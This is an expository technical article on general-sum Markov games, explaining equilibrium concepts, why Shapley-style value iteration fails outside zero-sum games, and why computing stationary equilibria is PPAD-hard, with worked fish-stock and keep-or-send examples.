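# General-sum Markov games with function approximation and non-additive rewards: which structures keep them tractable

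## Markov games, policies and equilibria

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several players who act repeatedly in a shared environment. At each step, every player chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and all the players' actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953. With a single player, it becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. If there is only one state, it is an ordinary game played repeatedly. Economists use Markov games to study price wars and tacit collusion, and computer scientists use them to study programs that learn alongside each other.

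The theory works best for two players with exactly opposed interests, few states, and objectives that are sums of rewards. Much of what people want to model fails at least one of these conditions. Fishing fleets, firms and drivers have interests that partly conflict and partly agree. Most realistic environments have too many states to list, so an algorithm has to estimate values with a fitted function, which is called function approximation. Some objectives are not sums of per-step rewards. For example, a player may care about risk or about the share of time it spends in each state. Each departure breaks a different part of the standard method, and researchers have looked for extra structure that makes each problem manageable again.

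### The game and its payoffs

A discounted Markov game with $m$ players is a tuple

$$G=\big(\mathcal S,\ (\mathcal A_i)_{i=1}^m,\ P,\ (r_i)_{i=1}^m,\ \gamma,\ \mu\big).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is a finite set of states and $\mathcal A_i$ is player $i$'s finite set of actions. A joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ lists one action per player. Player $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s,a)$ when the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor $\gamma\in[0,1)$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the first state. All players see the state and then act at the same time.

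Suppose the players follow a joint policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing joint actions. Player $i$'s value from state $s$ is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s\Big].$$

When the policy depends only on the current state, the sum splits into the current reward and the discounted rewards that follow, $V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E[\,r_i(s,a)+\gamma V_i^{\pi}(s')\,]$. Here $V_i^{\pi}(s')$ is the continuation value, the payoff the player expects from the next state onward.

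*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the sum as written above, while *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) multiplies it by $1-\gamma$ to keep values on the same scale as single rewards. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the scaled value is an error of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the unscaled one. Many papers also replace discounting with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps. The two settings are closely related, because rewards more than about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps away contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the scaled value, and an algorithm can stop play there.

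As a running example, two players share a fish stock that is either Full or Empty. In each season when the stock is Full, each player either restrains or harvests. The row player's reward comes first in each cell.

| Stock is Full | Other restrains | Other harvests |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2, 2; stock stays Full | 0, 3; stock becomes Empty |
| **Harvest** | 3, 0; stock becomes Empty | 1, 1; stock becomes Empty |

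An Empty stock gives both players a reward of 0 forever, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.5$. With only one season, this would be the prisoner's dilemma, because harvesting gives each player a higher reward whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both restrained. Future rewards change the calculation, since permanent restraint by both players is worth $2+1+0.5+\dots=4$ to each.

The fish stock is a general-sum game, which means the players' rewards can be related in any way. Two special cases are much easier to handle. In a two-player zero-sum game, $r_2=-r_1$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, all the $r_i$ are equal, and a central planner who controls every player faces an ordinary Markov decision process over joint actions.

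Players with a common interest can still fail to coordinate on the best outcome. Garrido-Merchán gives a one-state example with three actions, where the players each receive 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. They receive $-20$ if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 0 for any other mismatch. Against a partner who explores at random, the three actions have average rewards of $-3.33$, $-4.67$ and $1.33$. If both players choose by these averages, they pick the third action and receive 4 instead of 10.

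### Policies

Policies differ in the information they use. A stationary Markov policy depends only on the current state, for example "restrain whenever the stock is Full". A time-dependent (or nonstationary) Markov policy may also depend on the step number, for example "restrain for ten seasons, then harvest". A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, which allows promises and punishments. In the fish stock example, knowing the history adds little to knowing the step number, because a stock that began Full and is still Full has only one possible past. Most games have exponentially many histories, so a policy that uses them may be impractical even to write down.

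Policies also differ in whether the players randomise independently. Under a product policy they do, so $\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_i \pi_i(a_i\mid s)$. A correlated policy can be any distribution over joint actions. For example, if both players see the same coin flip each season, restraining on heads and harvesting on tails, each restrains half the time and their actions always match. No product policy with those frequencies can make their actions always match. To correlate their actions, the players need a shared source of randomness when they play, such as a public signal, a mediator, or a random seed that every program can read.

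How often the players draw that shared randomness matters. If they toss a coin afresh each season, their correlated policy is still stationary and Markov. If they toss it once at the start and then restrain for ever or harvest for ever, the policy is not Markov, because the first toss correlates their actions across seasons. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases, since a policy with an initial seed can be a mixture of stationary policies without being Markov itself. The payoffs also differ. One initial toss is worth $\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot1=2.5$ to each player, while the value with a fresh toss every season solves $V=\tfrac12(2+0.5V)+\tfrac12\cdot1$, which gives 2.

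### Nash equilibrium

If the policies of all players except $i$, written $\pi_{-i}$, are fixed, stationary and Markov, then player $i$ faces a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions include the other players' randomness. An optimal policy for this process is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. Since a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, player $i$ gains nothing by using history against such opponents. We therefore only need to check stationary deviations to determine whether any player can gain by deviating.

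A Nash equilibrium is a product policy $\pi$ from which no player gains by deviating alone. For every player $i$, every alternative policy $\pi_i'$ and every state $s$,

$$V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)\ \le\ V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every finite discounted Markov game has a Nash equilibrium in stationary Markov policies. Their fixed-point arguments show that an equilibrium exists but don't provide a fast way to find one.

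The fish stock is small enough to solve by hand. Let each player restrain with probability $p$ when the stock is Full, and let $V$ be the value of a Full stock to each. A player who restrains gets something only if the other restrains too, in which case it earns 2 now and keeps the Full stock for next season:

$$\text{restrain: } p\,(2+0.5V).$$

A player who harvests earns 3 or 1, and the stock is then Empty whatever the other does:

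$$\text{harvest: } 3p+1(1-p)=1+2p.$$

If $p=1$, restraint is worth $V=2+0.5V$, so $V=4$. Harvesting would bring only 3, and permanent restraint is an equilibrium. If $p=0$, harvesting is worth 1 and restraining alone is worth 0, so permanent harvesting is an equilibrium as well. For $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, a player will randomise only if both actions are worth the same, and that common worth is $V$. Substituting $V=1+2p$ into the first expression gives

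$$p\,(2.5+p)=1+2p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p^2+0.5p-1=0,$$

whose positive root is $p=(\sqrt{17}-1)/4\approx0.78$. The value is then $V=1+2p\approx2.56$.

The game has exactly three stationary equilibria, all symmetric, worth 4, about 2.56 and 1 to each player. Restraining is the better reply when the other player restrains with probability above 0.78, and harvesting is better when that probability is lower. In equilibrium, therefore, both players restrain, both harvest, or both restrain with exactly the threshold probability.

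In a two-player zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria have the same value, and a player can use its strategy from one equilibrium against the opponent's strategy from another without doing worse. Neither holds in the fish-stock game. An algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium there may find one with a payoff of 4 or one with a payoff of 1. A player who restrains as in the first equilibrium against an opponent who harvests as in the last gets 0, and would have done better by harvesting.

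### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE, satisfies the same inequality as a Nash equilibrium, except that $\pi$ may be correlated. The deviating player ignores the shared signal and draws its actions independently from $\pi_i'$, while the others keep their part $\pi_{-i}$ of the correlated policy.

The policy in which the players toss a shared coin each season passes this test. A player who obeys the coin gets 2. A player who ignores it faces an opponent who restrains half the time, and gets $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot1=2$ by always harvesting or $4/3$ by always restraining, so neither deviation improves on obeying. But the shared-coin policy is not a Nash equilibrium, and neither is the policy in which each player tosses a private coin. With private coins, each player gets $12/7\approx1.71$ but could get 2 by always harvesting.

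A correlated equilibrium has to survive a cleverer kind of deviation, in which the player first sees its recommended action and then decides whether to take it. Write $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ for the action that player $i$ substitutes when the recommendation in state $s$ is $a_i$, and $\phi_i\circ\pi$ for the resulting joint policy. The condition, for every player, every state and every substitution rule, is

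$$V_i^{\phi_i\circ\pi}(s)\ \le\ V_i^{\pi}(s).$$

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a CCE. Garrido-Merchán uses rock-paper-scissors to show that a CCE need not be a correlated equilibrium. A mediator picks rock, paper or scissors at random and recommends the same choice to both players, so every round is a draw. No fixed action does better than 0 on average, so this is a CCE. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will also play rock and can win by switching to paper, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

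The extra freedom can also benefit all players. In one version of the game of chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium has an expected total payoff of about 9.33. A mediator can raise this to 10.5 by telling both drivers to swerve half the time, and telling each driver to go straight while the other swerves a quarter of the time. Neither driver can gain by disobeying.

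In a Markov game, the timing of the recommendations also matters. The inequality above assumes that players hear each recommendation when they reach the state. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the stricter normal-form correlated equilibrium, where each player sees its whole recommended policy before play starts and must still want to follow it. The fish-stock coin satisfies the weaker condition because on heads restraint is worth $2+0.5\cdot2=3$, the same as harvesting, and on tails harvesting is clearly the better choice. It fails the stricter condition because a player who knows that today's toss is heads and next season's is tails gets $2+0.5\cdot1=2.5$ from obeying but 3 from harvesting at once.

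### Approximate and perfect equilibria

In the middle equilibrium of the fish-stock example, each player uses a probability of $(\sqrt{17}-1)/4$, which cannot be written as a finite decimal. Most results therefore concern approximate equilibria. An $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium or an $\varepsilon$-CCE is a policy from which no deviation of the relevant kind gains more than $\varepsilon$. If both players round their probability to 0.78, the best deviation gains less than 0.002. An approximate equilibrium need not be near an exact one, because the definition bounds only the gain from deviating.

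There is also a choice about where the inequality must hold. The versions above are perfect: nobody gains from any state. A non-perfect equilibrium has to satisfy the inequality only on average over the first state,

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\big[V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}\big[V_i^{\pi}(s)\big]+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the two players toss private coins when the stock is Full. Starting from Full, a player can gain $2-12/7\approx0.29$ by always harvesting instead, so this policy is a poor approximation to a perfect equilibrium. If the stock starts Full with probability 0.01, the same policy is a non-perfect $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ around 0.003, and if the stock always starts Empty, the policy is an exact non-perfect equilibrium. Non-perfect equilibria allow arbitrary behaviour in states that are rarely or never reached, so proving that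 they are hard to find is a stronger result than proving the same for perfect equilibria.

### Computing an equilibrium and learning one

Computing an equilibrium assumes that the whole tuple $G$ is known, and the concern is running time. Learning an equilibrium requires inferring $P$, and often the rewards too, from observed play. A game can need little running time but a lot of observed play, or the reverse.

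An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, rather than growing like $2^n$. For Markov games, whether an algorithm is polynomial depends on which quantities count as the input. The reward table has one entry per player for each state and joint action, and ten players with four actions each already have over a million joint actions. A method that is polynomial in the size of this table is therefore exponential in the number of players. Running time can also depend on the required accuracy $\varepsilon$. Anagnostides and colleagues find an $\varepsilon$-approximate normal-form correlated equilibrium of an $n$-player game with $S$ states, horizon $H$ and at most $A$ actions per player in time of order $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, times a factor polynomial in the input length. With two or three players, this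 bound is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the other parameters, but the exponent grows with the number of players, which makes the method impractical for fifty.

The usual evidence that an equilibrium problem has no polynomial-time algorithm is that it is hard for the class PPAD. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) explains that PPAD contains search problems in which a solution always exists and is quick to verify. The model problem, End-of-Line, is set in an enormous network where every node has at most one incoming and one outgoing arrow, and a short program computes the neighbours of any node. Given a node with an outgoing arrow and no incoming one, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist because the path from the given node has to stop somewhere. Following the arrows always works, but the path may have exponentially many nodes, and nobody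 knows a general shortcut.

A problem belongs to PPAD if it can be translated efficiently into End-of-Line. It is PPAD-hard if End-of-Line can be translated efficiently into it, so that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Chen and Deng proved in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete (in PPAD and PPAD-hard) even in one-shot games with two players. A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and $\gamma=0$, so finding a Nash equilibrium is at least as hard in Markov games. A CCE of a one-shot game is easy to find, because the inequalities that define it are linear in the probabilities and linear programming can solve them. In Markov games, however, Farina and colleagues, among others, have proved that finding even a CCE in stationary policies is PPAD-hard.

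PPAD-hard problems are conjectured to need more than polynomial time, and the conjecture is well supported. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes that standard cryptographic assumptions rule out polynomial-time algorithms for PPAD. In *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) still consider it unlikely that P = PPAD, which would make all these problems easy.

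*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines sample complexity as the smallest number of observations that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. This number depends on how the learner gets its data. With a generative model, or simulator, the learner can sample the next state from any state and joint action it chooses. In the online setting, it observes only what happens as it plays the game. In the offline setting, it receives a fixed set of past records.

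The most direct method with a simulator is to sample every combination of state, joint action and step equally often, estimate the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and then solve the estimated game as if it were the true one. Chen and colleagues report that, up to logarithmic factors, about

$$\frac{S\,H^4\prod_{i=1}^m A_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples are enough for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, where $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the horizon and $A_i$ the number of player $i$'s actions. The bound is the same for a Nash equilibrium and for a CCE. The computing cost is not: the last step of the method is PPAD-hard for Nash equilibria of general-sum games, and feasible for CCE. So it is possible to have all the data one needs for a Nash equilibrium and still be unable to extract it in reasonable time.

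The product in that formula is the number of joint actions, and the formula's dependence on it is called the curse of multiagents. For ten players with four actions each, the product is $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$, while the sum of their action counts is 40. Better sampling can replace the product with the sum when the goal is a CCE, so the curse comes from the direct method rather than the learning problem.

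Conversely, some equilibria are easy to compute but impossible to learn. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of perfect CCE in time-dependent policies. Given the tuple, one can approximate them efficiently by working backwards from a distant final step. But a learner who can only play from the starting distribution may never see some of the states in which a perfect equilibrium must hold. If the fish stock always starts Empty, the players never learn the reward for harvesting a Full one. Even when it starts Full, the first harvest ends the useful part of the run, so the players need at least three runs to see all four joint actions once.

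## Why the zero-sum method fails with general-sum payoffs

Value iteration can solve a two-player zero-sum Markov game by guessing the value of every state and repeatedly correcting the guesses. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) showed that this works from any starting guess. With general-sum payoffs, the same procedure can give very different answers from nearly identical guesses, and in some games it never settles on an answer.

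### Shapley's argument

Suppose $V(s)$ is the current guess of what state $s$ is worth to player 1. If the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$, player 1 can expect

$$r_1(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

These numbers form the payoff matrix of a one-shot game, called the stage game at $s$. One round of value iteration (a backup) replaces each $V(s)$ with the value of the stage game at $s$.

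Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that every zero-sum matrix game has exactly one value, so the backup is well defined. This value is the payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

If every entry of a matrix changes by at most $\delta$, the value also changes by at most $\delta$. Player 1 can keep the old optimal strategy, which guarantees at least the old value minus $\delta$. Player 2 can also keep the old optimal strategy, so the new value is at most the old one plus $\delta$.

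Now take two guesses $V$ and $W$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. The stage game averages them over next states and multiplies them by $\gamma$, so its entries differ by at most $\gamma d$, and so do the values. Writing $T$ for the backup,

$$\max_s|TV(s)-TW(s)|\ \le\ \gamma\max_s|V(s)-W(s)|.$$

A map that shrinks distances like this is a contraction. It has only one fixed point, because applying the map would bring two fixed points closer together, but fixed points don't move. Repeated backups converge to this fixed point from any starting point.

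In Shapley's model, the game stops after each step with probability at least $s>0$, so the contraction factor is $1-s$ instead of a discount factor. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) shows that if no single payoff exceeds $M$ in size, the payoffs after the first $t$ steps add at most $(1-s)^tM/s$ to the expected total. The fixed point is therefore the value of the game with no limit on its length, and both players can secure it with stationary policies by playing an optimal strategy of the stage game in each state.

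In an example from Garrido-Merchán, play alternates between two states whose matrices have values 0 and 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. The true state values are about 4.74 and 5.26. If the estimates start at zero, the largest error is initially 5.26. Each backup cuts it by a tenth, so it is below 0.03 after 50 backups.

### The jump in the fish-stock game

In a general-sum game, each player has its own continuation value, and the natural replacement for the minimax value is each player's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. But the stage game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives this as a reason Shapley's iteration has no general-sum counterpart.

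In the fish-stock game, let $V$ be the guess for a Full stock's value to each player. Mutual restraint pays each player $2+0.5V$, and a player who harvests against a restraining partner gets 3, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium of the stage game exactly when $V\ge2$. Mutual harvesting pays each player 1 and is an equilibrium for any $V$.

At $V=2.01$, the stage game has three equilibria: mutual restraint, worth 3.005 to each player; mutual harvesting, worth 1; and a mixed equilibrium, worth about 2.99. At $V=1.99$, mutual restraint would still be worth 2.995, but harvesting is the better action whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is mutual harvesting, worth 1.

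Suppose the algorithm always selects the equilibrium that is best for both players. From a starting guess of 2.01, value iteration gives 3.005, then 3.5025, and approaches 4. From 1.99, it gives 1 and stays there. A difference of 0.02 in the guess becomes a difference of 2.005 after one backup, about a hundred times as much, and further backups widen it. Both limits are values of stationary equilibria, so value iteration converges to an equilibrium value in this example, but which one depends on the starting guess.

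The zero-sum bound fails because, with general-sum payoffs, a player can be nearly indifferent between two actions that have very different effects on the other player. Close to $V=2$, a player who switches from restraint to harvesting gains only 0.005, but the partner loses about 3. In a zero-sum game, the partner would lose exactly 0.005.

Monotonicity also fails. Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, derives Shapley's bound partly from the fact that raising the continuation values can't lower a zero-sum stage game's value. In the fish-stock game, the mixed equilibrium is worth $1+4/V$ for $V\ge2$, which falls from 3 to 2 as $V$ rises from 2 to 4. A more valuable future makes restraint more attractive, so the players stay indifferent only if each restrains less often.

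At 1.99, mutual restraint is still an approximate equilibrium, because no player can gain more than 0.005 by abandoning it. More generally, if no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, every equilibrium of the old stage game is a $2\delta$-equilibrium of the new one, with payoffs within $\delta$ of the old ones.

Allowing approximate equilibria makes individual policies robust to small errors in the continuation values, since an equilibrium already found remains an approximate one. But the backup is still discontinuous. At $V=1.99$, a tolerance of 0.005 admits both restraint and harvesting, and the algorithm still has to choose between their values, 2.995 and 1. A rule that picks restraint whenever it is a 0.005-equilibrium only moves the jump from $V=2$ to $V=1.99$.

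A rule that always picks mutual harvesting would have no jump in this game, but it would never find the equilibrium worth 4. Alternatively, the algorithm can carry the whole set of possible payoffs from round to round without choosing one, as *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) does for correlated equilibria. The backup on sets is monotone, so Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point, but there may be several, and the algorithm has to store objects much more complicated than one number per player and state.

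None of this prevents computing an equilibrium when the horizon is finite. The algorithm in Kearns, Mansour and Singh's *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* works backwards from the last step, using any rule to select among the equilibria at each stage. The result is a Nash equilibrium because each player's choice at each step is a best reply, given later play that is already fixed. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the infinite-horizon version fails to converge.

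### A game in which value iteration cycles

The method can fail even without multiple equilibria. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) uses a two-state game in which only player 1 has a choice in state 1 and only player 2 has a choice in state 2. The player choosing can either keep, which leaves the game in the current state, or send, which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is $3/4$.

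| State and choice | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No deterministic stationary policy is an equilibrium. If player 1 sends, player 2 prefers to send back and collect the 3 again. If player 2 sends, player 1 gets nothing from state 2 and prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps, player 2 would get nothing in state 1 and also keeps. If player 2 keeps, player 1 gets 3 at every step in state 2 and prefers to send.

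In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability $2/3$ and player 2 with probability $5/12$. This randomness is surprising because players usually randomise to hide their choice from someone who moves at the same time, but the players in this game move one at a time.

When a stage game has only one decision-maker, that player takes the action with the higher value, so the equilibrium is unique unless there is an exact tie. Even so, value iteration starting from zero settles into a cycle of five policies. The table shows the limiting values of this cycle, with player 1's first.

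| Backup | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 | Values of state 1 | Values of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | keep | 6.10, 6.28 | 9.10, 4.28 |
| 2 | send | send | 6.82, 6.21 | 4.57, 4.71 |
| 3 | keep | send | 6.12, 4.66 | 5.12, 4.66 |
| 4 | keep | keep | 5.59, 3.49 | 6.84, 4.49 |
| 5 | keep | keep | 5.19, 2.62 | 8.13, 4.37 |

After the fifth backup, state 2 is worth so much to player 1 that sending becomes the better choice, and the cycle starts again. In the stationary equilibrium, state 1 is worth 4 to player 1, but its value in the cycle never comes near 4. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that when the values start at zero, no equilibrium-selection rule makes them converge to those of the stationary equilibrium.

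The five policies do form another kind of equilibrium. Each backup adds a step at the beginning of the game, so the players should follow the policies in reverse order, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and then repeat. If a shared clock shows the current place in the cycle, neither player can gain by deviating at any point. Zinkevich and colleagues call this repeating, time-dependent Markov policy a cyclic equilibrium. They also define a correlated version, in which a referee with a clock recommends actions.

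Value iteration finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds in every two-player game with two states, at most two actions, deterministic transitions, one decision-maker per state and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The proof assumes that the algorithm selects the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

To see how common the problem is, Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds on random games with deterministic transitions. Among the games with one decision-maker per state where it failed to reach a stationary equilibrium, nearly half had no deterministic one. In the rest, one existed but the algorithm did not reach it. In 26% of the games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, none of the variants they tried reached a stationary equilibrium. The variant that maximises total payoff reached a stationary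 or cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

These frequencies depend on how the games were drawn, but cycling also occurs in quite different models. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (2020) gives an undiscounted example whose values oscillate even though the algorithm always picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) reports numerical examples in which the finite-horizon equilibrium approaches a cycle, and proves that any such cycle is a Nash equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game.

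If the last backup of value iteration changed no value by more than $\delta$, the final policy is a correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\delta\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is $3\delta$ in the game above. A user can therefore check the output without a convergence theorem, but the changes may never become small enough to pass the check.

### Why action values do not determine the policy

Many learning algorithms store an action value $Q_i(s,a)$, the payoff player $i$ expects if the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow the current policy. Exact action values are enough to act optimally in a Markov decision process, where the player can take the action with the highest value, but they aren't enough in the keep-or-send game.

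At the stationary equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1, and both worth 4 to player 2 in state 2. Each player is therefore indifferent, so the action values don't determine how often each should send, which affects the other player's payoff. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, state 1 is worth $4+2p$ to player 2, who is indifferent in state 2 only when $p=2/3$.

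Adding 0.25 to four of the rewards gives a second game. Player 1 now gets 0.25 instead of 0 for sending and 3.25 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps, while player 2 gets 0.25 instead of 0 both for sending and when player 1 keeps. In this game's unique stationary equilibrium, each player sends with probability $1/2$, but all eight action values are the same as before. An algorithm that uses only these values therefore can't give the right policy for both games.

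Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has such a twin. They note that an algorithm might avoid the problem by storing state values as well as action values. In the example, player 2's value for state 1 is $16/3$ in the original game and 5 in its twin, which is enough to recover player 1's probability.

The result undercuts a family of methods that began with Nash-Q, a learning algorithm from Hu and Wellman (1998). Nash-Q updates action values with the payoffs of a stage-game equilibrium, and its convergence proof relied on a lemma that this update is a contraction. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling, 2000) gives a counterexample to the lemma and repairs it with stronger assumptions. In the version that Garrido-Merchán describes, either every stage game met during learning must have a joint action that is best for everyone,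 or every one must have a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player loses when others deviate. This effectively limits the theorem to cooperative and zero-sum games.

### Fink's existence proof

A stationary equilibrium exists even where value iteration can't find it. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that it exists by applying the contraction to one player at a time.

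Let $x$ be a collection of stationary policies, one for each player. With the other players' policies fixed, each player faces a Markov decision process whose backup is a contraction, so the player has exactly one optimal value function. Let $\phi(x)$ be the set of policy collections in which every player plays a best response to $x$. A Nash equilibrium is an $x$ that belongs to $\phi(x)$.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such an $x$ under three conditions, which Fink checks. First, the possible policies form a closed, bounded and convex set. Second, each $\phi(x)$ is non-empty and convex, because a player with several best actions in a state can mix them freely. Third, if a sequence of policies and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic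 Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, extended the argument to infinite but compact action sets. Both proofs rely on payoffs adding up over time, so other objectives need a separate existence argument.

In the keep-or-send game, player 1's best response is to send if player 2 sends with probability below $5/12$, and to keep if that probability is higher. Player 2's best response is to send if player 1 sends with probability above $2/3$, and to keep if that probability is lower. At each threshold, every mixture of the two actions is a best response, so the jumps that disrupt value iteration become connected segments. The two segments cross at the equilibrium.

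The theorem gives no procedure for reaching that crossing. If the players start from a deterministic policy and repeatedly switch to best responses, they cycle through the same four deterministic policies forever. Searching a fine grid of policies would find an approximate equilibrium, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of probabilities to set.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, point out that proofs based on Kakutani's theorem don't in general show that a problem belongs to PPAD. They replaced Fink's set of best responses with a continuous function, adapted from Nash's own existence proof, that shifts probability towards actions that do better than the current policy:

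$$f(\pi)_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+g_i(s,a_i)}{1+\sum_{b}g_i(s,b)},\qquad g_i(s,a_i)=\max\big(0,\ Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)-V_i^\pi(s)\big).$$

Here $Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)$ is the value to player $i$ of taking $a_i$ once while the others follow $\pi$, then returning to $\pi$. The fixed points of $f$ are exactly the stationary equilibria, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists. But $f$ is not a contraction in general. Deng and colleagues prove that it stretches the distance between two policies by at most a factor of $11nS^2A_{\max}^2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $n$ is the number of players, $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. This bound is 16,896 for the keep-or-send game, whereas Shapley's iteration needs a factor below 1. Their proof places the search for an approximate stationary equilibrium in PPAD, which makes the problem PPAD-complete.

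## Stationary equilibria and why they are hard to compute

Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of a Markov game is PPAD-complete, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. In one-shot games the usual remedy is to settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), but this fails in Markov games if the policy has to be stationary. Finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard even with two players, two actions per state and a fixed error tolerance. It stays hard when the players take turns, and also when one player controls every transition.

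### Why linear programming no longer works

In a one-shot game, let $x(a)$ be the probability of joint action $a$ and $u_i(a)$ player $i$'s payoff. The distribution $x$ is a CCE if, for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b$,

$$\sum_a x(a)\,\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big]\ \le\ 0.$$

The payoffs are known numbers, so every condition is linear in the unknown probabilities, and linear programming finds a solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The average of two CCEs is also a CCE, because averaging preserves linear inequalities.

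Stationary CCEs of a Markov game don't have this property. In the fish-stock game, permanent restraint and permanent harvesting are both equilibria, and therefore both CCEs. Suppose instead that the players see a fresh shared signal each season, which tells both to restrain with probability $q$ and both to harvest otherwise. The value of obeying solves $V=q(2+0.5V)+(1-q)$, so

$$V=\frac{1+q}{1-0.5q}.$$

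A player who ignores the signal and always harvests gets $3q+(1-q)=1+2q$. At $q=1/4$, obeying yields about 1.43 and always harvesting yields 1.5, so this mixture of two CCEs is not a CCE. The policy is a CCE only if $q=0$ or $q\ge1/2$. No system of linear inequalities in these probabilities has exactly those solutions, because any system that holds at $q=0$ and $q=1/2$ also holds at every $q$ in between.

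Because $q$ affects both today's reward and the value of a Full stock tomorrow, $V$ is a ratio of polynomials. In general, the values of a stationary policy $\pi$ are $V_i^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_i^\pi$, where $P_\pi$ is the transition matrix under $\pi$ and $r_i^\pi$ lists the expected reward in each state. The inverse makes the values nonlinear in the policy.

In a Markov decision process, one can avoid the inverse by solving for the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, because the value is linear in those frequencies. With several players, the payoff from obeying is still linear in them, but the payoff from deviating is not. A deviation changes how often the game visits each state, so its payoff depends on the other players' action probabilities in each state. Computing these probabilities requires dividing one frequency by another,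 which makes the inequality nonlinear.

If the policy may depend on the time step, backward induction removes the difficulty, because the algorithm has already computed all later values when it reaches a given step. Backward induction can't compute a stationary policy this way, since there is no last step to start from.

### Hardness when the players take turns

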